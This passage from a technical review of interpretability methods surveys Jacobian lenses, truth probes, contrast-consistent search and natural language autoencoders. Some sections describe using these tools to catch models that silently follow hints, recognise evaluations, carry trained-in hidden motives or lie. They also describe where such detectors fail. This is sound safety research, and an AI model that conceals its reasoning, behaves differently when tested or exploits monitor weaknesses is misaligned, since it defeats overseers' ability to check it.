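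In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's readouts had even less to do with the question. Its matrix was almost the identity there, and when Gurnee and colleagues removed the constant $b_\ell$, its readouts became nearly the same as the logit lens's. Its better predictions in those layers came from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input, so they showed what the model tends to write in general and almost nothing about the text it was processing.

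### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, at Anthropic, published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. They take a hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ and work out how a tiny change to each of its numbers would change the final hidden state, both at that position and at every later one. They then average these effects over all pairs of positions and over a thousand text sequences of 128 tokens each:

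$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

This gives one matrix per layer, which replaces $M_\ell$. Computing the matrices takes many backward passes through the model, but this computation happens only once. After that, each reading requires a single matrix multiplication.

In any one prompt, a concept may have effects specific to that prompt. In the Sagrada Familia sentence, for example, strengthening Spain makes "Madrid" more likely. Averaging over a thousand unrelated texts largely cancels out these effects and leaves the general tendency of the Spain direction to make the model write "Spain" at some point.

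Including later positions matters too. Neel Nanda's invited review, *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model already recalls basketball at "Jordan", although the next word is not "basketball". A lens that includes later tokens is therefore more likely to show "basketball" there than one that considers only the next token. Versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position scored only slightly better than the logit lens, so Nanda attributes most of the gain to later tokens.

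Gurnee and colleagues call the J-lens causal and the tuned lens correlational. For example, suppose a number in the final hidden state equals $x + w$, where $x$ comes from the layer we are reading and $w$ arrives through attention from another position. If $w$ usually equals $x$, the final number is usually 2 higher when $x$ is 1 higher, and a line fitted to the data has a slope of 2. Increasing $x$ alone by 1 raises the final number by only 1, so the value in the Jacobian is 1.

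The average slope and the fitted slope would be the same if hidden states followed a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and the final state depended only on them, a result that follows from Stein's lemma. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan et al., 2026) uses a similar argument to show when the J-lens approximates the best linear readout, and treats non-Gaussian activations and nonlinear layers as sources of error. The J-lens can therefore differ from a fitted lens for good reasons, such as the one in the example, or because a single matrix summarizes many nonlinear layers poorly.

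### How well the lenses find a known step

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts in which the model has to compute a known word that is neither in the prompt nor the next token. The sets included two-step questions, arithmetic, misspelled words, rhymes and short passages that evoke an unnamed concept. The researchers then checked whether the word was among a lens's top tokens at any layer.

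The J-lens did best on all six sets, though only modestly better than the logit lens on the two-step questions and the passages. The tuned lens came last. It found almost nothing on the passages and the rhymes, presumably because the next token there was a full stop or a line break. Editing directions from the J-lens also had larger effects on the answer.

This test measures only how often an expected word turns up. A lens that also produced many irrelevant words would score just as well, but an investigator who doesn't know what to look for would have to sort through them. Nanda expects false positives and regards the J-lens as better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. In a comment on his review, a reader reported early results from using the lens to detect when a Qwen2.5-7B model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746, against 0.690 for a simple classifier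 based on word frequencies, a smaller lead than the reader had set as the threshold in advance. It did not seem to produce false positives on controls with nothing hidden.

Replication has been quick, partly because the method takes little compute. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten prompts were enough for it to beat the other two lenses. Nanda and his students Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia used 25 prompts for Qwen 3.6 27B and reproduced several of the paper's experiments.

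Results on small models are weaker. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026), a self-described beginner reports that the logit lens recovered GPT-2 small's next token better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested. This is consistent with the original paper, in which the J-lens was also the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token. But the J-lens also did worse on the next few tokens, where it should have an advantage. GPT-2 is a favourable case for the logit lens, and the test did not cover intermediate steps, so I would not generalise from it to larger models. An online tutorial, *The Jacobian lens*, tested for intermediate steps in a model with 0.8 billion parameters. The J-lens beat the logit lens, but both scored close to zero on rhymes (0.039 against 0.031) and evocative passages (0.053 against 0.003). The scores may be low because a model this small computes few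 intermediate steps.

### Tokens that appear everywhere, and concepts that never do

The J-lens removes one source of bias but keeps others, because it still uses the unembedding. In the GPT-2 replication, for example, both lenses include a constant that the model adds to each token's logit. This constant correlated strongly with how common the token is (0.656). With it, the median rank of the correct next token in the logit lens at the earliest layer was 43. Without it, the median rank worsened to 910. Much of the logit lens's apparent success at that layer came from giving high scores to common tokens regardless of the input.

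Some tokens also turn up for no clear reason. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) used lenses to find hidden behaviours that they had trained into Qwen3.5-4B. When they decoded the changes in the model's weights, the J-lens usually ranked the word that revealed the behaviour higher within single layers than the logit lens did. It rarely helped once they combined the layers, because it also raised the rank of the same unrelated tokens in many layers.

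They had more success with the J++-lens, a variant by Ayonrinde and Lindsey. It sorts hidden states into eight clusters, computes a Jacobian for each, and combines the eight with weights chosen so that the lens shows the correct intermediate step on a set of practice questions. It improved the results in all 12 of their settings. Unlike the J-lens, however, it needs examples of correct readouts, so it is fitted in part to what researchers expect to see.

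Other concepts never appear because no single token stands for them. The J-lens has one direction per token, and a token's score depends on how far the hidden state points in that direction. "Blackmail" takes more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so Gurnee and colleagues saw only "black", and for "photosynthesis" they saw at best "phot". Qwen's vocabulary, however, includes single Chinese tokens for whole phrases such as "what does it mean", and Nanda's group found these tokens in the readout after ambiguous sentences. A model with an English vocabulary might represent the same thing but have no token that would show it.

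Gurnee and colleagues tried to fill this gap with a *template lens*. For each of about 12,700 common words $w$, they had Claude write passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. They averaged the hidden states at the end of those passages, $\mu_w$, and compared them with the average over all words, $\mu$:

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how hidden states normally vary, so the formula gives less weight to directions that vary a lot. The small constant $\lambda$ keeps the calculation stable. The template lens finds "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words. Because it relies on correlations with the upcoming word, it sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

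The largest omission is everything the model doesn't represent as words it might write. Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt hidden states from small sets of J-lens directions. About 25 directions per position were active at above-chance levels, and together they never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained. The lens therefore misses most of a hidden state, although their interventions suggest that the small part it captures matters a great deal for multi-step answers.

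The model uses some of the content that the lens doesn't show. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with fixed-width lines, it broke them at about the right column, which requires some record of line length. Yet no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared at twenty positions in the same passage. The absence of "Spain" from a readout is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept.

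According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), the Jacobian lens favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay consistent across positions and contexts. Measurements on several open models agree. The lens is therefore well suited to detecting stable topics and facts, but a step that the model uses briefly, at one position and in one kind of problem, is likely to be harder to see.

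### Three bands of layers

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, what the J-lens shows changes markedly at two depths. Up to about 38% of the way through the model, the readouts are mostly noise. From there to about 92%, they contain abstract content, such as Mars in the planet question. In the last layers, they switch to the token the model is about to write. Gurnee and colleagues first saw the three bands when they compared the geometry of the lens's directions across layers, and four further statistics change at roughly the same depths:

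| Statistic | Up to 38% | 38% to 92% | After 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the top tokens include the model's next token | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| How strongly the scores peak on a few tokens (excess kurtosis) | Near zero | High | Falls |
| How often nearby positions share a top token, relative to chance | Near chance | Highest | Falls towards chance |
| Share of the available dimensions that the lens's directions span | Small | Large | Largest |

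The boundaries are approximate. The researchers examined 25 evenly spaced layers, which makes the transitions look sharper than they are, and in some models the change is more gradual. They also describe their choice of the upper boundary as somewhat post hoc.

A more basic problem is that all of these statistics come from the J-lens. The early layers may contain nothing that the model could put into words, or the lens may fail to read what they contain. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't fully separate these explanations. The earlier the lens starts, the more layers it has to summarise, so it is probably least accurate in the early layers.

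They also ran one test without a lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a blend of the vectors for two countries and varied the proportions. In early layers, the hidden state moved smoothly from one country to the other as the blend changed. From about 38% of the model's depth onward, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. Something seems to change in the model at this depth, but this doesn't imply that the earlier layers are empty.

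The best evidence that they are not comes from the R-lens, which Blank and colleagues (2026) describe in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*. They suspected that errors build up as the Jacobian is calculated backwards through the layers. To limit these errors, they used three rules from *RelP* (2025), a method for tracing a model's behaviour to its components. The first rule treats the scaling factor in each normalisation as a constant, the second does the same for the nonlinear factor in the feed-forward layers, and the third divides credit equally between two signals that the network multiplies together. The rules don't change the model's activations.

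The R-lens made the early readouts much clearer. For "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" from layer 2, and the J-lens only from layer 14. At "Jordan" in the basketball sentence, the R-lens showed "basketball" at layer 4 and the J-lens at layer 20. The R-lens showed more of the expected words in every model except the smallest, and its lead grew with model size. Blank and colleagues conclude that it is "clearly false" that early layers contain nothing for a lens to reveal.

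I think they are right about that, but an early "Japan" is not necessarily a step in the model's reasoning. At layer 2, the hidden state is still close to the vector for "sushi", which may resemble the vector for "Japan" simply because the two words often occur together. But in most models, removing the R-lens's directions from the first half of the layers reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens's directions, which suggests that the model uses at least some of this content. The modified rules also make the R-lens harder to interpret. The J-lens approximates the average effect of a small change to the hidden state, while the R-lens deliberately alters these effects, mainly because the altered versions work better.

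Other researchers already apply the bands to models in which nobody has measured them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) averages J-lens scores over layers 24 to 58 of 63 because these correspond to 38% and 92% of depth. *U-Space* (2026) reads three models at two-thirds of their depth for a similar reason. Fixing the layers in advance is good practice because it stops researchers from choosing whichever layer gives the best result, but the right layers may differ between models and even between lenses. When Blank and colleagues repeated the geometric comparison on Qwen3.6-27B, they found four or five bands with the J-lens and only two or three with the R-lens.

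## Trained readers: probes and models that describe activations in words

A lens scores the tokens in a model's vocabulary, so it can't directly show a property such as whether a sentence is true. Researchers can read such properties with a probe, which they train on hidden states with known labels. They can also have a language model describe a hidden state in sentences. Both methods can find things that lenses miss, but their output can also include information that comes from the probe's labels or the language model's own knowledge rather than from the hidden state.

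### Building a probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used a standard recipe to find out whether a model separates true statements from false ones. They took 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true, and ran each one through Llama 3.1 8B. After every layer, they recorded the hidden state at the final full stop, where attention can gather information from the whole sentence. They then trained a separate classifier for each layer on 70% of the statements and kept the rest for testing:

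$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma\bigl(w \cdot (h_\ell - \mu_\ell)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\mu_\ell$ is the average hidden state of the training statements, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability (2 becomes 0.88, and −2 becomes 0.12). Logistic regression adjusts the weights $w$ so that true statements get probabilities near 1 and false ones near 0. The weights form a direction in the space of hidden states, hence the term "truth direction" in papers on this subject.

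The usual test score is the AUROC, the share of pairs of one true and one false statement in which the probe scores the true one higher. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. From layer 4 onward, the probe was nearly perfect on the held-out statements.

The held-out test is essential because the probe can fit almost any set of labels for its training statements, including random ones. It has 4,096 weights, one for each number in this model's hidden state, and only 1,116 training statements.

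### Contrast-consistent search

Training a probe on labels limits it to questions people can already answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid using labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question.

For each question, they write one text that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No", and record the hidden state of each. They subtract the average "Yes" state from all the "Yes" states and the average "No" state from all the "No" states, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then gives each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training minimises this loss, averaged over all questions:

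$$L = \bigl[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\bigr]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could make it zero by always answering 0.5, so the second term is small only when one of the probabilities is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.05. In the second case, the final probability of "yes" is the average of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, or 0.85.

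Swapping $p^+$ and $p^-$ leaves the loss unchanged, so CCS separates answers into two groups without identifying which group is true. Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, and CCS reached 71.2% on average, compared with 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. When they put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell by 9.5 points, but CCS's did not fall. The wrong answers may not have caused the drop, because correctly answered questions had a similar effect.

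The loss doesn't measure truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes/no property of the questions. For example, a probe has zero loss if it gives $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ for questions with an even number of words, and the reverse for questions with an odd number.

This proves that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. In experiments with film reviews, training did find them. Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS's accuracy at telling whether a review was positive fell to chance, and in many training runs it perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". When they added a sentence such as "Alice thinks it's positive", CCS found Alice's opinion rather than whether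 the review was positive.

CCS therefore seems to find whatever differs most prominently between the paired texts. Burns and colleagues' results support this. They reached 70.1% accuracy, almost as high as with CCS, using only the direction along which the differences between paired hidden states varied most.

### When the probe has learned the task itself

A held-out test doesn't rule out memorisation if the same words appear in training and testing. Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes that label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. A probe could do well by memorising each word's usual category, such as noun for "city", even if the hidden state contained only the word's identity.

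To measure this, they built a *control task*. Each distinct word gets a random category and keeps it in every sentence, so "city" might always be an adverb and "Paris" always a verb. The model can't have learned these categories, so the probe has to memorise them. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. These are their results for ELMo, an older language model:

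| Probe | Real categories | Random categories | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network is only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real task, but it is far better at memorising. Its high accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo.

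The control also changed which layer looked best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Accuracy may have been higher on the first layer only because each word's identity was easier to read there.

Low selectivity doesn't prove that a probe is useless, though. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that otherwise seemed to learn little by itself still scored 74.48% on random categories. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can account for success on a control task. The hidden state contains the word's identity, which alone determines the random category. Selectivity is more useful for comparing probes than as a threshold each probe must meet.

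Controls also have to test for the specific shortcut that might inflate a particular probe's score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a written chain of reasoning would help a model if inserted into another run. States from early in the chain helped more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 original probes beat these controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on the other.

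### When the text gives the answer away

A probe may also pick up something that merely accompanies the label, as with the judges in the first section, where the length of an answer predicted much of its quality label. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring how well a simple classifier does with the text alone, and calls this the *floor*. The *ceiling* is the best score that the full input allows. A probe's result is then the share of the gap that it closes:

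$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Some published results look much weaker when compared with predictions from word patterns alone. Probes that read a user's age, gender, education and social status from Llama 2's hidden states had accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, but predictions from word patterns in the conversations had accuracies of 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations came from role-play designed to reveal these attributes, so the scores don't show whether the model represents them. Word patterns alone also predicted whether statements comparing two numbers were true, with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99.

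Other probe results hold up well when the topic changes. Garg trained the text classifier on number comparisons and tested it on statements about Spanish translations, where its accuracy was 0.49, or chance. The published truth probes scored 0.97 on the same transfer. Wording that works as a clue in one dataset rarely works in another, so transfer is a much better test of a probe than accuracy on similar statements.

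Poulis and colleagues found a failure of this kind. Their probe for statements about cities was almost perfect at layer 4, but between layers 4 and 10 it got nearly every negated statement backwards. For example, it scored "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. It was probably detecting whether the city and the country belong together, which matches the truth only in sentences without "not". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well. The problem didn't show up in the test on held-out statements because none of them contained a negation.

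### Choosing the best layer

Researchers often train a probe at every layer and report the best one. Some of that score can be luck. Suppose a model has 32 layers, none of which contains the property, and the test set has 300 statements. Each probe's accuracy then varies around 50% with a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. If the layers were independent, the best of the 32 would score about 56% on average. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation is smaller, but not zero. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the layer on one set of data and reporting the score on another.

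The choice of layer can affect a study's conclusions as well as the probe's score. Poulis and colleagues found that probes for simple facts worked from early layers, while those for arithmetic and for counting in longer lists worked only from much later ones. A study that probed only an early layer could therefore wrongly conclude that a model represents whether facts are true but not whether sums are correct.

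### Whether truth probes transfer

The results so far leave open whether a model has one general representation of truth or many separate ones. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), using Llama 3.3 70B and five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. They chose layer 33 for its performance across these same datasets, so the scores may be slightly too high.

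The probes failed on two kinds of lying that were not used in that choice, with an AUROC of about 0.55 on each. In one, the model gave up its original answer to a science question after a supposed expert stated a different one. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expected false statements and true ones counted as lies. A probe for factual truth should have scored close to 0 on this second kind. A score near 0.5 suggests that the probes did not reliably track either factual truth or the user's expectation.

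Yet a single probe trained on all of these datasets did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specialised truth directions both exist, and that a probe trained on one dataset picks up a mixture of the two. This is plausible, but the joint probe was trained on examples of every kind of lie in the test, so its success doesn't mean that it would detect a new kind.

Post-training also seems to affect how well probes detect lying. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements detected the first kind of lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70B model, but only 0.62 in the chat version.

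Probes can also fail on harder statements. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on sentences stating how many of two cities are in a country, then tested it on sentences listing five cities. Its AUROC was 0.57, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the information was present but in a different direction. Even putting "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the original one. The models had 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

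*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that truth probes for medical questions failed on negation and on text from a different source, but mostly kept working when the language changed between formal and informal. Since a probe can be robust to style and still fail when the task changes, one meant to detect a model's lies needs to be tested on cases that resemble those lies.

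### Readers that answer in sentences

A probe can predict only the property that its labels define. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) lets researchers ask about a hidden state in words instead. They run the model on a source prompt, copy one hidden state, and then run the model on a second prompt that contains a placeholder, such as the "x" in "The color of x is green or purple?". At a chosen layer of the second run, they replace the placeholder's hidden state with the copied one and let the model finish its answer. The second prompt doesn't include the source text, so anything in the answer about that text must come from the copied state or from the model's priors.

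Other researchers train a model to answer questions about hidden states. Such models, sometimes called *activation oracles*, learn from examples where the answer is known, such as when an earlier instruction told the model being read what to do. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained several and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by about 10% in either direction. The oracles also invented answers with confidence. When asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, one produced an unrelated theory about memorable brand names. The training data was narrow, so better-trained oracles may make fewer such errors, but a question always contains hints that an oracle can use to guess the answer.

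*Natural language autoencoders* (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic, avoid the question altogether. They consist of two models that both start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives a hidden state $h$ in place of one token and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* sees only this description and tries to produce the original hidden state. Training rewards both for a small squared error:

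$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\bigr]$$

Here $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. Untrained copies produce nonsense, so the researchers first train both models on summaries written by another Claude model. After this training, the reconstructions explain 30 to 40% of the variance in the hidden states, which rises to 60 to 80% after reinforcement learning.

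The descriptions can be useful. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an AI agent had to discover the hidden motive of a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% with other tools. NLAs also indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark, against less than 1% of real conversations. The comparison with real conversations matters because one suspicious description among 50 sampled tokens was enough to flag a whole transcript.

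### Why a good reconstruction can contain false statements

The training score applies to the description as a whole and measures only how close the reconstruction is to the original hidden state. Suppose the hidden state is (1, 0) and the description "a text about Korean royal history" leads to the reconstruction (0.8, 0.1). The squared error is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. Now suppose the verbalizer adds the false claim that the text mentions King Jungjong. Texts about this king have similar hidden states, so the reconstruction moves to (0.9, 0.1), the error falls to 0.02, and training rewards the false claim.

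*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues more generally that a false clause scores as well as a true one if its wording leads to the same region. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore assesses separately whether each claim is true and whether removing it makes the reconstruction worse.

The measured errors fit this account. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the descriptions against the text Claude had read, and found false claims "at a substantial rate". The rate stayed roughly flat during training even as the reconstructions improved. Broad themes were right more often than details such as names and quotations. For example, one NLA description of a couplet about a rabbit quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt.

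On average, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and then check them with other methods, including interventions.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a separate early version of the method by Chalnev, who found that a description could pick out the right hidden state from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. However, ordinary linear probes classified the same hidden states better than the descriptions did. A description can therefore identify a hidden state without giving much information about it. Conversely, a description with several false claims can still help an investigator if the true ones separate the right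 explanation from its rivals.

More training does not reliably improve NLAs. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether NLAs could reveal hidden knowledge, misleading hints and silent fabrications. All the scores improved early in training, but some later got worse. Bazzani and Mossing improved the results by, among other changes, giving the NLA hidden states from several layers and positions. They also reduced the number of false claims.

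Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured false claims only among claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. Claims about the model's reasoning can't be checked this way. If an NLA describes Claude as suspecting a test, the suspicion may be in the hidden state, or the verbalizer may have recognised the test by itself, which it could do because it is a copy of Claude.

### When the reader reports what is usual

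The broccoli experiment in the first section tested for this problem in Patchscopes. Gong and colleagues collected 1,146 nouns and looked up the two colours that appear most often with each in a large sample of web text. The source prompt gave the noun its second most common colour, as in "Here is a purple broccoli". They then copied the noun's hidden state into a question that offered both colours, asked it with the colours in both orders, and counted how often the model named the colour from the source prompt.

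Patchscopes was 11.84 to 28.47% less faithful, depending on the model, for nouns whose usual colour the model strongly preferred than for nouns without such a preference. Colour frequencies in web text only partly explain which nouns caused problems, with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.62.

Their remedy, BALOR, measures the reader's bias and subtracts it. It runs the question a second time with the word "broccoli" in place of the copied hidden state. The logits of this run, $l^*$, show what the model would answer from general knowledge. BALOR combines them with the logits $l$ from the run with the copied state:

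$$l_{\text{new}} = (1+\alpha)\,l - \alpha\,l^*$$

The following numbers are invented, with $\alpha = 1$:

| | Green | Purple |
|---|---|---|
| With the copied hidden state, $l$ | 3 | 2 |
| With the word "broccoli", $l^*$ | 4 | 1 |
| Corrected, $2l - l^*$ | 2 | 3 |

The copied state makes purple more likely, but still less likely than green. The correction raises the probability of purple from 27% to 73%. It ranks the answers the same way as subtracting half of $l^*$ would, so it is a milder version of the empty-prompt correction that Zhao and colleagues applied to output logits.

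BALOR improved the results for all four models in the colour test. The table shows how often each model named the colour from the source prompt, first when the question offered two colours and then when the model had to complete a sentence with any colour.

| Model | Two options, before | Two options, after | Open answer, before | Open answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37.1% | 49.4% | 5.4% | 52.1% |
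| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.1% | 71.7% | 14.2% | 69.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.4% | 56.4% | 11.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 48.2% | 73.5% | 18.4% | 68.9% |

The open answers are better evidence that the hidden state contained the colour, because suppressing green still leaves many other colours to choose from. With only two options, any method that penalises green will produce purple, and a random guess would be right half the time.

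However, the right answer was the less usual attribute in every case, so the comparison favors readers that avoid the obvious answer. If the copied state supports "green" less strongly than the word "broccoli" does, BALOR can change a correct "green" to "purple". A fairer test would include cases where the usual attribute is correct, such as green broccoli.

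## How much information survives to the logits

Probes on hidden states can find a great deal of information that a model's answer doesn't show. The model may discard this information before it reaches the output, or the logits may still contain it in entries that the researcher did not read.

### What the architecture guarantees

The prompt affects the logits only through the hidden states. If we know the states at some layer $\ell$ for every position up to the last, we can compute the logits without seeing the prompt. A general result, the data-processing inequality, therefore limits what the logits can contain. Let $X$ be the prompt or any fact about it, $H_{\ell,\le t}$ the states at layer $\ell$ up to position $t$, and $z_t$ the logits at that position:

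$$I(X; z_t) \;\le\; I(X; h_{L,t}) \;\le\; I(X; H_{\ell,\le t})$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits one quantity provides about another. The logits cannot contain more information about the prompt than all the states of an earlier layer combined.

The inequality does not apply to a single position, because attention can add information from other positions. In the Sagrada Familia sentence, the state at the final "is" begins as the vector for the word "is", which would be the same in a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. Attention later adds information about Spain from the position of "Familia". Most studies read one position, so they may find more information in the logits than in an early layer, or less than in a middle layer.

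The step from the last hidden state to the logits loses very little. In Llama 3.1 8B, the unembedding turns 4,096 numbers into 128,256 logits, each a weighted sum of the same 4,096 numbers. With so many more equations than unknowns, we can usually solve for the normalised state:

$$\mathrm{norm}(h_L) = (W_U^\top W_U)^{-1} W_U^\top z$$

The main information lost is the length of the final state vector, which the normalisation removes. Any linear probe on the normalised final state can therefore be rewritten as a weighted sum of logits with the same accuracy.

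Much more information is lost when the reader keeps only the logits of a few answer tokens. Suppose a model must detect whether an image contains a sphere, and its final state has only two numbers, one for whether there is a sphere and one for its colour. The logits below are made up.

| Image | Final state | Yes | No | blue | red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue sphere | (2, 1) | 2 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
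| Red sphere | (2, −1) | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 |

The logits for "Yes" and "No" are the same for both images, so only the other two logits carry information about the colour, and they determine it completely.

### Yes/no questions about images

Fedzechkina and colleagues measured how much real models lose in this way. They showed three models computer-generated scenes with three to ten simple objects, many of them blurred or covered in noise, and asked questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?". At the position where the model produces its one-word reply, they recorded the hidden state at every layer and the largest final logits. They trained linear probes on each to predict properties of the object in the question.

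These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The first three columns give accuracy, averaged over the possible values of the property. The last gives the error in predicting the amount of noise, where 1.00 is the error from always guessing the average.

| What the probe reads | Colour | Shape | Size | Noise error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Best hidden layer | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
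| Top 2 logits | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| As many logits as layers | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Twice as many logits as layers | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| 15 times as many logits as layers | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.02 |

The models have 33 to 41 layers, so a few dozen logits are enough to recover the colour almost as well as the best hidden layer. The top two logits, which correspond to "Yes" and "No", recover it barely better than chance.

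Those two logits predicted the noise only weakly, even though the models tended to switch from "Yes" to "No" as images became noisier. The paper says they predict noise with high accuracy, but the error of 0.78 is only modestly better than guessing the average. For the type of noise, the accuracy was 0.37 with Qwen3-VL-8B and about 0.5 with the other two models, compared with 0.33 by chance.

The accuracies for colour and shape also overstate how much information about the image survives in the logits. The question always names the shape and often the colour, so a probe can recover them from the wording. Properties that the question didn't mention were harder to predict, but a probe still predicted them well from half as many logits as the model has layers.

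Fedzechkina and colleagues also applied a tuned lens to each layer, kept its scores for "Yes" and "No", and compared the scores from all layers with an equal number of final logits. The final logits predicted colour better in all three models (0.85 against 0.62 in Qwen3-VL-8B) and size about equally well. However, the scores for two words capture very little of the information in a hidden state. A stricter test would compress the best hidden layer to the same number of values.

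### Background objects

Hidden states keep a clear advantage over logits for objects that the question didn't ask about. A probe on the best hidden layer of Qwen3-VL-8B predicted the number of background objects with an average error of 0.60. The error was 1.78 with the top two logits, 1.27 with twice as many logits as layers, and 0.84 with 15 times as many logits as layers. Always guessing the same number gave an error of 2.00. The ranking was the same for the other two models. For some properties of the background objects, the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-8B gave accuracies of 0.65 to 0.67, while even the largest set of logits stayed at chance, with 0.50 to 0.51.

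In ordinary photographs, the gap between hidden layers and logits nearly closed when the probes used enough logits. The researchers trained probes to predict whether a photo contained a person when the model had been asked about a different object. For Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy was 0.94 from the best hidden layer, 0.50 from the top two logits, 0.73 from twice as many logits as the model has layers, and 0.92 from 13 times as many logits as layers.

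Part of the remaining gap may come from the smaller number of values. Fifteen logits per layer give about 500 or 600 numbers, while a hidden state in models of this size has several thousand. For noise and for the properties of the object in question, a probe on the last layer did about as well as one on the best layer, and the full logit vector determines the last hidden state except for its length. Most of the loss for these properties therefore comes from keeping so few logits, and little of it occurs between the best layer and the last. This may not hold for the background objects, because the comparison between the last and best layers did not cover them.

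None of these results shows that the models used the information to answer.

### Correct answers the model does not give

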